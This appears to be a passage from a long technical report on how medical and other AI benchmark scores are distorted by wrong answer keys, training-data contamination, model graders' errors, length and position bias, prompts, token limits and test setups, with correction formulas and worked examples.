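Few of the flagged questions have plainly wrong keys. The auditor rated 22 keys as wrong, besides the three that were outdated. In 37 cases another option was as good as the key, and the other 63 questions were ambiguous or flawed in some other way. One question asks whether the Barthel index, a scale of everyday abilities, is adequate by itself to measure how stroke patients fare. The key is "yes", but all twelve models answered "no".

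Removing the 125 questions raised every model's score by two to three points and left the ranking almost unchanged. The only change was that two DeepSeek models, which had been tied, ended up 0.3 points apart. A question that every model misses lowers all their scores equally, so removing it can't change the order.

The correction of two to three points is much smaller than in physics, but it may be too low. The audit left out 1,076 questions on which the four leading models agreed but some weaker ones failed. It also flagged none of the 60 questions sampled from the 1,448 that all twelve models solved, but that result is still compatible with a flaw rate of about 5% among those 1,448.

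The auditor may also have made the same mistakes as the models under test. On 94 of the 107 questions that every model missed, at least eight models chose the same answer instead of the key. The auditor's flag stood in 59 of these cases, and in 45 the second reviewer's own answer matched the models' choice. The models may all have been right, or they may all have learned the same error from similar training text. Nananukul and Kejriwal treat the flagged questions as possible errors for clinicians to review.

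Human review also found problems, but it doesn't provide an error rate. For *Medmarks* (2026), a practising physician read samples from MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and CareQA. Some questions referred to a missing photograph or summary, and others were garbled or clinically misleading.

### SWE-bench Verified: deflation and inflation in one benchmark

SWE-bench, published in 2023, tests whether a model can fix real bugs. It uses resolved bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a report and the code as it was before the fix, and writes a change. Hidden tests, mostly written by the person who fixed the bug, serve as the answer key by checking whether the change works.

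Many of the tests in SWE-bench turned out to be unfair, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers on each. OpenAI kept 500 and released them as SWE-bench Verified, described in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). This version became a standard test for new models. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

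OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures on the benchmark were the models' fault. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts, and they judged 59.4% of these problems flawed.

- **Tests that were too narrow (35.5%)** required one particular way of writing the fix. In one problem the tests call a function named `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the bug report. A correct fix with a differently named function fails.
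- **Tests that were too wide (18.8%)** checked for things that the report doesn't mention. One original fix had solved three separate bugs. The problem describes only one of them, and the tests cover all three.

About 82 of the benchmark's problems, or 16%, are flawed. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the flawed ones would score about 84%, and the best models were close to that limit.

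But some models did solve problems that should have been nearly impossible. GPT-5.2 passed 31, worth 6 points on the benchmark. In one, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the report doesn't clearly specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning shows that it took the parameter from memorized release notes for a later version of the software.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each problem for up to 15 turns to draw out what they remembered. GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce parts of some original fixes or problem descriptions word for word. GPT-5 could see the fixes and might have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to check whether it had. The exercise shows that all three models had trained on some of the problems, but not how many.

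Nobody can correct the score afterwards, even with the formula. If the 31 problems are among the 82 flawed ones, GPT-5.2 matched the flawed tests 38% of the time. For a model with that rate and a score of 80.9%, accuracy on the sound problems would be (80.9 − 0.164 × 38) / 0.836 ≈ 89%, which makes the score 8 points too low. But memory may also have helped the model on the sound problems, which would inflate the 89% by an amount nobody has measured.

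OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. After auditing SWE-Bench Pro too, it withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter marked 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. Agents supervised by researchers judged 200 tasks broken (27.4%), and human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%).

Some of these flaws inflate the score. In 9.4% of the tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The agents' figure was 4.1%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passed only sound ones could score at most 70%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks, through weak tests, memory or good guesses about what the tests required.

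### Finding suspect items with item response theory

Experts are expensive, so it helps to know which keys to check first. Item response theory, a statistical model from exam research, estimates an ability for each test-taker and a difficulty for each item from the same table of right and wrong answers. The chance that a model with ability *θ* matches the key of an item is

*l* + (*u* − *l*) / (1 + exp(−*s*(*θ* − *d*)))

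Here *d* is the item's difficulty and *s* sets how sharply the chance changes with ability. The floor *l* is the chance for very weak models, which can still guess, and the ceiling *u* is the chance for very strong ones.

On a sound item, the share of answers that match the key rises with model ability towards a ceiling near 100%, however hard the item is. On an item with a wrong key, that share falls as ability rises, because weak models spread their answers across the options and sometimes pick the recorded one, while strong models choose the right answer and are marked wrong. For example, weak models might match the key 30% of the time, average ones 20% and the strongest 3%.

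Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, built a detector on this difference. They estimated the abilities of 114 models from items that fit the general pattern. They then fitted each item twice, once with the ceiling fixed at 100% and once at 0, and treated the item as suspect if the curve with the zero ceiling fit the answers better.

They flagged 874 of about 19,000 items this way. Among the 200 most suspicious, excluding items that were a matter of taste, GPT-5.4 judged that 95% had wrong keys. It did so after weighing arguments from several strong models, so the check relies on the same kind of judge as the detector. Land and Bikel confirmed many of the errors by hand, though GPT-5.4 sometimes upheld a key when "no single best answer" would have been fairer.

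The method is less proven on exam questions than the 95% suggests, because the task in most of the benchmarks is to pick the best of several chatbot replies, and automatic rules created many of those keys. The mathematics and science benchmarks contained 30% of the items but only 32 of the 874 flags.

A much simpler method did nearly as well. Ranking items by how many of the ten best models gave an answer different from the key had 91.5% precision in the top 200. The detector's precision in the top 100 fell as fewer models were used, from 98% with all 114 models to 90% with 29, 85% with 15 and 71% with 7. With seven models, simply counting the answers that differed from the key was slightly better.

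Both methods fail on a hard item where weak models guess and strong models choose the same tempting wrong option, because the answers look the same as they would if the key were wrong. The builder should therefore review flagged items and never change their keys automatically. The detector also has to leave out items that every model answers the same way, so the builder should separately check any that all the models miss.

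The flagged items are also useful for detecting contamination. On the preference benchmarks, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a model that scores chatbot replies, matched 78% of the suspect keys, while similar models matched 38%. It may have trained on the benchmark's answers or on data made by the same rules. Once experts have confirmed which keys are wrong, a builder can calculate how often each model matches them, which is the *b* in the formula.

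### Mistakes that audits make

Auditors make errors of their own, and a confident correction can replace one wrong score with another.

**Careful reviewers can disagree about whether an answer is wrong.** The two hand relabellings of ImageNet agree on whether a label is right for only 86% of the images. The share of labels judged wrong is 11.1% in one and 15.7% in the other. In the physics audit, pairs of reviewers gave different verdicts on 56 of 196 questions. The reviewers had read an AI's opinion of each case beforehand, which may have made them agree more often.

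**Models used as auditors miss errors, and two audits can make the same mistake.** On ImageNet-A, Guo's human annotator found about 10% of the labels wrong, while two model judges found 4%. In the MedCalc-Bench audit, an earlier check, in which the model saw the original answers, flagged 26.6% of the items, close to the 27.3% from the recomputation. But Gemini 2.5 Pro did both, so a rule it misunderstood would have affected both figures.

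**Errors in an audit's own code can produce its result.** *Auditing the Audit* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) reports such errors in its own test of whether safety benchmark scores change when the format or wording of the questions does. On two benchmarks, the program saved the altered answer labels in a place that the scoring code never read, so the model saw the original prompts every time. The format would have appeared to make no difference. In another case, the code could read an answer from only 44% of one model's replies and counted the rest as wrong. While fixing the first problem, the researchers introduced a bug that made every measured change exactly zero, and they noticed it only by looking at individual outputs.

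A builder can measure an audit's reliability by planting items whose status is known. Mix in some items with deliberately wrong keys and some whose keys two specialists have confirmed, and don't tell the auditors which they are. If they flag a share *F* of the ordinary items, catch a share *h* of the planted errors and wrongly flag a share *m* of the confirmed items, the estimated rate of wrong keys is

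(*F* − *m*) / (*h* − *m*)

Suppose the auditors flag 15% of the ordinary items, 18 of 20 planted errors (90%) and 4 of 50 items with confirmed correct keys (8%). The estimated share of ordinary items with wrong keys is then (15 − 8) / (90 − 8) = 8.5%, little more than half the share they flagged. This estimate is approximate because there are so few planted errors, but it shows whether the auditors tend to overcorrect.

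Corrections also have to reach the people who use the suite. MedCalc-Bench's builders released two revised versions around the end of 2025, but the Stanford team concluded that the scores Anthropic reported in its January 2026 healthcare launch probably came from the original. A builder who changes any answer key should give the suite a new version number, list the changed items, and rerun the older models.

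## How should free-text answers be graded?

Free-text answers need a rubric and a grader, which in a large suite is usually a model. The same grader can inflate the scores of weak models and deflate those of strong ones. The statistics researchers use to compare graders with physicians mostly don't show this, so a builder needs to know how often the grader accepts wrong answers and how often it rejects right ones.

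### Adding up points

The best-known medical rubrics are in HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 health conversations. OpenAI had 262 physicians write 48,562 criteria, typically about 11 per conversation, and used GPT-4.1 to grade answers against them.

1. The tested model writes the next reply in the conversation.
2. The grader reads the conversation, the reply and one criterion, and decides whether the reply meets it. It does this separately for every criterion.
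3. The reply earns the points of each criterion it meets. Desirable content has positive points, and harmful or unhelpful content has negative points.
4. The score is the total divided by the most points a reply could earn:

score = (points of all criteria met) / (sum of the positive points)

Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the guide to an open-source version of the test, gives the example of a 45-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes who is about to start insulin but is scared of needles and worried about low blood sugar. The table applies that example's rubric to three invented replies.

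| Criterion | Points | Thorough reply with an invented fact | Short, accurate reply | Short reply with an invented fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains why she may need insulin | +5 | met | met | met |
| Explains how to monitor safely | +7 | met | | |
| Addresses her fear of needles | +6 | met | | |
| Refers her to her doctor for the dose | +4 | met | met | |
| Invents clinical information | −8 | met | | met |
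| Is too technical | −2 | | | |
| **Score** | | **14/22 = 64%** | **9/22 = 41%** | **−3/22 = −14%** |

The thorough reply contains an invented fact but still scores higher than the short, accurate one, because points for one criterion can make up for failing another. Whether that is acceptable depends on how dangerous the invented fact is, and the builder decides whether to allow it by setting the size of the penalty.

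Small differences in the formula also change the score. HealthBench keeps negative scores for single replies and raises only a negative overall average to zero. *EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026), a test of AI agents that search the medical literature, raises each reply's negative score to zero. The three replies above average 30% under HealthBench's rule and 35% under EvidenceAgentBench's.

Gumus also describes grading a blank answer as an easy way to find badly worded criteria. On the first run, the grader treated the blank answer as a refusal to help on 14 of 30 items and penalized it, so Gumus reworded that criterion to require an explicit refusal.

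### Requiring a minimum

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClinConsensus*, tried to stop replies from collecting easy points while missing what the patient needs. Their benchmark has 2,500 Chinese cases, each with 30 yes-or-no criteria of equal weight. A reply that meets fewer than 10 scores zero. One that meets *n* criteria, with *n* at least 10, scores

(*n* − 9) / 21

An answer that meets 10 of the 30 criteria scores 4.8%, one that meets 15 scores 28.6%, and one that meets all 30 scores 100%. Some points are easier to earn than others. The 11 tested models met 60.2% of the general criteria, such as including suitable disclaimers, but only 38.8% of the criteria about the particular case.

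Zheng and colleagues call the rule "conjunctive in spirit", meaning that a reply shouldn't be able to make up for one failure with success elsewhere. The rule achieves this only in part, because a reply can reach the minimum by meeting any ten criteria, and each further criterion counts the same. A reply that meets 29 of 30 criteria would score 95% even if the one it misses is telling a patient with a heart attack to call an ambulance. Zheng and colleagues leave heavier weights and penalties for unsafe advice to future work. A builder who wants a minimum that success elsewhere can't offset should name the criteria that every reply must meet and give zero to any reply that misses one.

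The minimum also had less effect than it appears to from the scores. GPT-5.2 met 52.1% of the criteria but scored 32.9% under the new rule. Subtracting nine from every count explains nearly all of that gap, since a reply that met 52.1% of its criteria would score about 32% under the rule, though Zheng and colleagues present such gaps as a weakness that averages hide. The 11 models ranked in the same order either way.

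The minimum came from physicians' answers to 285 of the cases, which met an average of 10.2 criteria when other physicians graded them. The median was 9, below the minimum, so at least half of these answers would have scored zero.

### Checking a grader against physicians

Researchers test a grader by having it judge answers that physicians have also judged, then summarising the agreement in one number. Each of the usual measures of agreement leaves out something a builder needs to know.

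**Macro-F1.** HealthBench's grader had a macro-F1 of 0.709, according to Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, about as good as the physicians' agreement with each other. For criteria that a reply meets, F1 is

2 × (both say "met") / (2 × (both say "met") + disagreements)

The same calculation for "not met" gives a second F1, and macro-F1 is the average of the two, with a maximum of 1. It gives a low score to a grader that always picks the more common label. Physicians marked 77% of the criteria in HealthBench's check as met, so a grader that always answered "met" would agree with them 77% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only 0.44.

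However, macro-F1 doesn't show whether the grader is too lenient or too harsh. Suppose replies truly meet 50 of 100 criteria. Grader A accepts all 50 and wrongly accepts 20 more. Grader B accepts only 30 of the 50 and nothing else. Both have a macro-F1 of 0.79, but A gives a score of 70% and B gives 30%.

Similarly, GPT-5.1, the main grader in ClinConsensus, agreed with two groups of physicians almost as well as the groups agreed with each other (average macro-F1 of 0.759 versus 0.772). Yet it marked 36.9% of the criteria as met, while the physicians marked 51.0% and 54.3%. The tested models therefore faced a stricter grader than did the physicians whose answers had set the minimum of ten.

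HealthBench's figure of 0.709 is also weak evidence about the thousands of physician-written criteria that each apply to a single conversation, because the check covered 34 criteria that recur across many conversations.

The **intraclass correlation (ICC)** is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the answers rather than between the raters. Bedi and colleagues report an ICC of 0.47 between MedHELM's jury of three model graders and clinicians, compared with 0.43 between clinicians. They first rescaled each rater's scores to the same average and spread, so the ICC can't show whether the jury's scores are inflated. It would have been the same if the jury had scored every answer a point too high.

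The estimate also comes from only 56 answers, and its 95% interval runs from 0.10 to 0.69. The jury did better than clinicians on one of the two sets of answers (0.63 against 0.52) and worse on the other (0.31 against 0.46). BERTScore, a program that only measures how closely an answer's wording matches a reference text, reached 0.44 overall.

**Cohen's kappa.** Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

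(agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Lasik and colleagues found a kappa of 0.649 between their grader, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and medical experts on 743 answers to Polish exam questions. They had first removed one expert whose judgements differed sharply from the others', which probably raised the figure.

Kappa depends on how many answers are right as well as on the grader. If two raters agree on 90% of answers, kappa is 0.80 when each accepts half of the answers but only 0.44 when each accepts nine in ten. Kappas from different suites are therefore hard to compare.

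### When physicians disagree

Borgohain and Mariathas analysed the 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians behind HealthBench's check. Usually two physicians judged whether a reply met a criterion, and the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

They then divided the variance in the "met" and "not met" labels by source. Differences in strictness between physicians explained 2.4%, and differences in difficulty between criteria explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% is specific to one reply judged on one criterion, and it includes real differences in quality between replies as well as disagreement. The variance within a pair of yes-or-no labels is half the rate at which the pair disagrees, so a disagreement rate of about 22% gives 0.11 out of a total variance of 0.18. Roughly 60% of the variance is therefore disagreement about the same reply, including any physician's own inconsistency from one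 day to the next.

Choosing the physicians more carefully would hardly reduce disagreement. Leaving out the votes of the seven physicians with the most unusual grading lowered the rate of disagreement by only 0.06 points. The analysis found no sign that physicians agreed more when grading within their own specialty, though their specialties had to be guessed. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no effect. A builder can prevent some disagreement by adding the missing facts, but missing context and ambiguous wording explain only about 3% of the variation.

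Disagreement among physicians limits what their verdicts can show about a grader. Suppose every criterion has a right verdict, and each physician independently reaches it with probability *a*. Two physicians then disagree with probability 2*a*(1 − *a*), which equals 22% when *a* is about 87%. A perfect grader would agree with a single physician 87% of the time, and a grader no better than a physician would agree 78% of the time, a difference of only nine points. A grader that had learned the physicians' shared mistakes could score above 87%.

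More physicians per answer would help. Under the same assumptions, the majority verdict of three would be right about 96% of the time. But when physicians disagree because they have different views of good care, a vote doesn't produce a right answer. Dropping such a criterion or reporting it separately is better than counting one side's view as the truth.

### Correcting the score for grader errors

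Two rates describe how a grader changes a score. Let *s* be the share of right answers that it accepts and *c* the share of wrong answers that it rejects. If a model's true accuracy is *p*, the grader accepts a share *o* of all its answers:

*o* = *sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)

Suppose the grader accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 80% of wrong ones. A model that is right 30% of the time scores 0.9 × 30 + 0.2 × 70 = 41%. One that is right 90% of the time scores 0.9 × 90 + 0.2 × 10 = 83%. The weak model's score is 11 points too high because the grader accepts some of its many wrong answers, and the strong model's is 7 points too low because the grader rejects some of its many right ones. The gap between the models shrinks from 60 points to 42.

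Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show where inflation turns into deflation:

(1 − *c*) / (2 − *s* − *c*)

For this grader that is 0.2 / 0.3 = 67%. Models below 67% score too high and models above it score too low.

Inspect Evals' replication of HealthBench shows a similar pattern. It used GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, in place of GPT-4.1.

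| Model | Published score, GPT-4.1 as grader | GPT-4o mini as grader | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16 | 22 | +6 |
| GPT-4o | 32 | 32 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35 | 39 | +4 |
| o1 | 42 | 40 | −2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52 | 47 | −5 |
| o3 | 60 | 51 | −9 |

The last four models answered only 250 conversations, the Gemini version had changed, and GPT-4.1 makes mistakes too. Still, the formula predicts the change from gains to losses if GPT-4o mini makes more errors. Inspect Evals tested three small graders on HealthBench's macro-F1 check and found no significant difference between them.

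To undo the distortion, rearrange the first equation as *o* = *p*(*s* + *c* − 1) + (1 − *c*) and solve for *p*:

*p* = (*o* + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1)

The 41% becomes (0.41 − 0.2) / 0.7 = 30%, and the 83% becomes 90%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits this correction to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

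The correction would matter in the Polish study. Its grader accepted 270 answers, while the experts accepted 220. Together with the kappa, these totals imply that the grader accepted about 85% of the answers the experts accepted and rejected about 84% of those they rejected. It was too lenient overall because the four models' answers were mostly wrong. The two kinds of error cancel when a model's true accuracy is about 51%, so the same grader should be too harsh on a model stronger than that. Qwen3.5-122B scored 63.1% on the open-ended questions, which the formula corrects to about 68%.

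That correction assumes that the grader makes the same errors on Qwen3.5-122B's answers as on those of four weaker models, which nobody has checked. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this assumption can fail badly. It compared two older models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers, and Gemma was better by 4.8 points. With Mistral Large as the grader, Gemma's raw score was 12.7 points lower than Qwen's, and a correction that used the same error rates for both models widened that gap to 33.0 points (95% interval 19 to 49).

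The cause was the quantity *s* + *c* − 1, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a useless one. It was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. The correction divides by this number, so when it is close to 0, a small mistake in the error rates becomes a large one in the result. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from −64 to +53 points.

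Even when the grader is good, the correction adds uncertainty, because the error rates come from a limited number of human labels. If physicians label *m*<sub>1</sub> right and *m*<sub>0</sub> wrong answers and the grader scores *n* answers in all, the variance of the corrected score is approximately

[ *o*(1 − *o*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)² *c*(1 − *c*)/*m*<sub>0</sub> + *p*² *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*<sub>1</sub> ] / (*s* + *c* − 1)²

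For the model with a true accuracy of 90%, 1,000 test answers and 100 labels each for right and wrong answers give the corrected score a margin of error of about 8 points either way. The raw score has a margin of only 2 points, but it is centred on 83% instead of 90%. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot sample first, then using the remaining labels on whichever kind of answer adds more uncertainty. For a model that is mostly right, that means labelling more right answers.

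The correction is safe to use when three conditions hold:

- The grader clearly separates right from wrong answers, so *s* + *c* − 1 is well above zero.
- The builder has measured *s* and *c* on each model's own answers to the same kind of question.
- The margin of error includes the uncertainty from the human labels.

Even these conditions may not be enough to rank two models that are nearly tied. On Fiedler's maths questions, the two models were almost equal, but one had a false lead of 6 to 9 points when they shared error rates, even though the grader's measured quality didn't differ significantly between them.

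Fiedler found another method, PPI++, more reliable when the grader is weak. It starts from the physicians' verdicts on a sample of one model's answers and uses the grader only for a small adjustment:

estimate = human score on the sample + *λ* × (grader's score on all answers − grader's score on the sample)

Suppose physicians accept 70% of 200 sampled answers, and the grader accepts 75% of the same 200 and 78% of all 2,000. With *λ* = 1, the estimate is 78 − (75 − 70) = 73%. The method chooses *λ* to minimise the variance, so a poor grader gets a *λ* near zero and the estimate stays close to 70%. In the biology test, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14 or 15 points, about three times the true gap.

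### Length, resemblance and overlap

Graders also make errors that depend on features of the answer other than its quality.

**Length.** About 39% of HealthBench's criteria concern completeness, so a longer reply has more chances to earn points, even when the grader makes no mistakes. HealthBench Professional therefore subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000, so a 5,000-character reply loses almost 9 points.

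Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026), in *MeditronFO*, measured the effect of a similar adjustment on the original HealthBench. They trained several open models on medical data, and most wrote much longer replies after training. For Apertus-70B, the average reply grew from 3,250 to 5,061 characters and the score rose from 39.4 to 49.3. With the adjustment, the score rose only from 35.7 to 40.3. Their version of Gemma 3 27B scored 1.4 points above Google's MedGemma before the adjustment and 2.2 points below it afterwards.

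Neither ranking is simply correct. Long replies take up a busy clinician's time, but a discharge summary may need 4,000 characters. A character limit also treats languages unequally, because Chinese needs far fewer characters than English to say the same thing. A builder should report the score both ways and set any length limit separately for each type of task.

**Resemblance to the grader.** Researchers have found that model graders can favour text like their own. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues had three graders choose between the replies of each trained model and its original version. For the small model EuroLLM-9B, Muse-Glimmer-30B preferred the trained version in 70.7% of comparisons, Gemma-4-31B in 50.5% and Qwen3.8-27B in 34.2%. Muse-Glimmer uses the same chat format as gpt-oss-120b, which wrote the training answers, so it may have favoured a familiar style. One case can't prove this,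 but a builder using only one grader could have reported a clear win or a clear loss, depending on the grader. The grader should come from a company whose models aren't in the comparison, which isn't the case for HealthBench Professional.

Asking a model to choose between two replies also introduces position bias. When Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues swapped the order of the replies, Gemma-4-31B changed its verdict on about a tenth of 576 pairs, and Nemotron-3.5 on more than a fifth. Grading one reply at a time against a rubric avoids this bias.

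Lasik and colleagues found that model graders relied more than experts did on how closely the wording matched the official answer. This can inflate the score of a reply that names the right disease but adds a harmful or false statement, which the grader may overlook. Experts also objected to invented medical terms, some of them hybrids of Polish and English. Relying on matching wording can also deflate the score of a correct reply that uses different words, much as the formula-checking software rejected equivalent expressions in physics. The rubric should list several acceptable answers and include a criterion for errors anywhere in the reply.

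### Scores from different graders

Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues also tested how much the choice of grader matters, using OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b at low reasoning effort. "Hard" is a set of 1,000 difficult HealthBench conversations, and "Consensus" uses only the 34 recurring criteria.

| Grader | All conversations | Hard | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI's published scores) | 53.0 | 22.8 | 90.6 |
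| Gemma-4-31B | 59.9 | 34.4 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 69.3 | 50.2 | 90.1 |

The two lower rows come from the same replies, so the grader accounts for the entire 9.4-point gap between them on all conversations. OpenAI's scores come from a separate run, but that is unlikely to explain much of the difference, since the published score was only 57.6 even at high reasoning effort.

Gemma-4-31B had passed the usual check for a grader, with a macro-F1 of 0.698 on HealthBench's physician labels, close to GPT-4.1's 0.709 and above the physicians' own 0.672. Even so, subtracting a constant wouldn't make its scores comparable to GPT-4.1's, because it graded 11.6 points higher than GPT-4.1 on the hard conversations and 6.4 points lower on the consensus criteria.

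Comparing scores from different graders can reverse a ranking. With Gemma-4-31B as the grader, gpt-oss-120b scored 59.9 and MedGemma 27B scored 54.8. Comparing MedGemma's 54.8 with gpt-oss-120b's published 53.0, which came from a different grader, would put MedGemma ahead.

High agreement between two graders doesn't rule this out. In Gumus's test, a second grader agreed with the first on 94% of decisions, but the disagreements changed the ranking of the agents. Most of them concerned a single 4-point penalty for citing an irrelevant source. When Zheng and colleagues replaced GPT-5.1 as the grader with a small model they had trained on physicians' decisions, GPT-5.2 stayed first, but a different model entered the top three.

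The builder should therefore report the grader and its exact version with every score, and keep the models' replies. When the grader changes, the builder can regrade the old replies without rerunning the models. Regrading still costs money. In MedHELM, grading made up about $7,300 of the estimated $11,700 for testing nine models. If that is too much, the builder can regrade a random sample of a few hundred replies from each model and compare the models on that sample only.

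## How do prompts, tools and settings change the score?

Meditron3-70B, an open medical model, scored 16.8% with one prompt and 55.8% with another on the same collection of Polish medical exams. A test setup that fails to draw out what a model can do deflates its score. Researchers call this under-elicitation. The usual causes are an example answer that biases the model's choice, code that misreads valid answers, a token limit that cuts off reasoning, low reasoning effort, missing tools that a practitioner would have, and refusals. Trying many setups on the test items and reporting the best result inflates the score.

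### Prompts and answer formats

An earlier benchmark built on the Polish exams used a prompt with a sample answer to show the required format. Lasik and colleagues compared the letters models chose under this prompt with the answer key and found that the models favoured the letter in the sample answer. The order in which the prompt listed the possible letters could also influence the choice. They wrote a plain instruction without a sample and, where they could, restricted the output to permitted tokens. Then they gave 21 models the original five-option questions with the earlier prompt and with the new setup.

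| Model | Old prompt | New prompt and constrained output | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meditron3-70B (medical) | 16.8% | 55.8% | +38.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.9% | 63.1% | +20.2 |
| PLLuM-70B (Polish) | 39.4% | 57.1% | +17.7 |
| Bielik-11B (Polish) | 55.0% | 55.8% | +0.8 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 75.8% | 75.1% | −0.7 |

Eighteen of the 21 models improved, and the average gain was 7 points. The strongest model's score barely changed. The two Polish models changed places, although PLLuM-70B's new lead is only 1.3 points and another reasonable prompt might reverse their order again.

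Copying the sample answer can't explain all of this. If a model copies the sample letter on a share *h* of the questions and answers the rest with its usual accuracy *a*, its score on five-option questions is about

(1 − *h*)*a* + 0.2*h*

Qwen3.5-9B would have to copy the sample on 47% of the questions for copying alone to lower its score from 63.1% to 42.9%. Meditron3-70B would score about 20% even if it copied the sample every time, and it scored less than that, probably because the scoring code couldn't read many of its replies. Lasik and colleagues changed the instruction and the output constraint together, so their results don't show how much each contributed. A builder could find out by running all four combinations on a few hundred items.

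Constraining the output is also risky, because it may have pushed Gemma-3-12B's score close to chance on the altered Polish questions.

Code that compares text can also reject a right answer because of its form. Ye, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?*, studied benchmarks in which a model answers a question about an image in a few words. In one item, the code rejected "Air France" as the name on an aircraft because the answer key had "Airfrance". They had a language model review about 37,000 answers that the official scoring had rejected. Human reviewers checked 570 of its verdicts and agreed with 97.6% of those that accepted an answer.

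On ST-VQA, a benchmark about text in photographs, 28–48% of each open model's answers that were officially marked wrong were acceptable, and counting them as correct raised scores by 7.5 to 10.8 points. On a set of machine-written questions about charts, where most answers are numbers, the correction was almost zero. The corrections can only raise scores, because nobody looked for wrong answers that the code had accepted. They hardly changed the order of the four open models, so on these benchmarks the official scoring distorts the scores more than the ranking.

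In a medical suite, the same billing code may appear as E11.9 or E119, and the same dose as 0.5 g or 500 mg. The builder should write a scorer that treats these forms as equal, then test it on correct answers in every form a clinician might use.

### Token limits and reasoning effort

Many current models write out private reasoning before they answer, and the reasoning tokens count towards the output token limit. A model that reaches the limit before answering scores zero on the item, even if it would have answered correctly with a higher limit.

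Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) describes an extreme case. The very small open model Qwen3.5-0.8B scored 7.9% on a mathematics test because it repeated itself on 93% of the problems until it reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. After GPT-6 Astra edited a tiny share of its weights, it looped on only 33.1% of the problems and scored 48.1%. But the unedited model scores 44–52% at the same token limit with its reasoning mode off, which is the developer's default. Against that fairer baseline, most of the apparent gain in mathematical ability disappears. Raising the token limit would probably have done little, since a model stuck repeating itself will reach any limit.

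Reasoning effort, a setting on many commercial models, controls how long the model reasons and can change which model ranks first. At its highest effort, Claude Fable 5.2 leads the overall index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. One level lower, it only ties with its rivals, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. A clinic that can't afford the highest level should test the model at the level it will use.

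### Memory, tools and refusals

A well-documented recent dispute about test setups concerns ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The model has to work out each game's rules and goal by playing it. The score compares the number of actions the model takes with the number people needed, and 100% means the model completed every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

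In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3's unpublished games and 13.3% on its public ones. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that OpenAI staff read some of the attempts and found two causes in the official setup. After every action, the setup discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again from a list of its moves and some brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the setup also dropped the oldest moves.

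OpenAI kept the reasoning between moves and, instead of dropping old moves, used compaction, where the model summarises a long history and continues from the summary. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI also measured its limit in tokens instead of characters, but says this made little difference because the game grids take about one token per character.

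ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* then tested the next model on unpublished games in two setups. One was ARC Prize's standard setup, and the other was adapted to OpenAI's models and keeps the reasoning and uses compaction.

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
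| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Reasoning effort changed the score by up to 45 points on the standard setup and by 3 on the adapted one. A builder who varied effort only on the standard setup would have concluded that effort was the most important setting. Low effort also scored lower than no reasoning, so more reasoning doesn't always help. The adapted runs cost less at every effort level.

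Tools can affect a score as much as memory does. A pharmacist checks drug interactions in a database, so a suite that gives the model no database tests whether it remembers them. GPT-5.4 gained 11 points from running inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, which suggests how much the surrounding product can add. Anyone who compares models with people should give both the same tools. In a third setup, where GPT-6 Astra could run code, it wrote a maze solver and other small programs for the games. ARC Prize treats that result as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the human players had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad.

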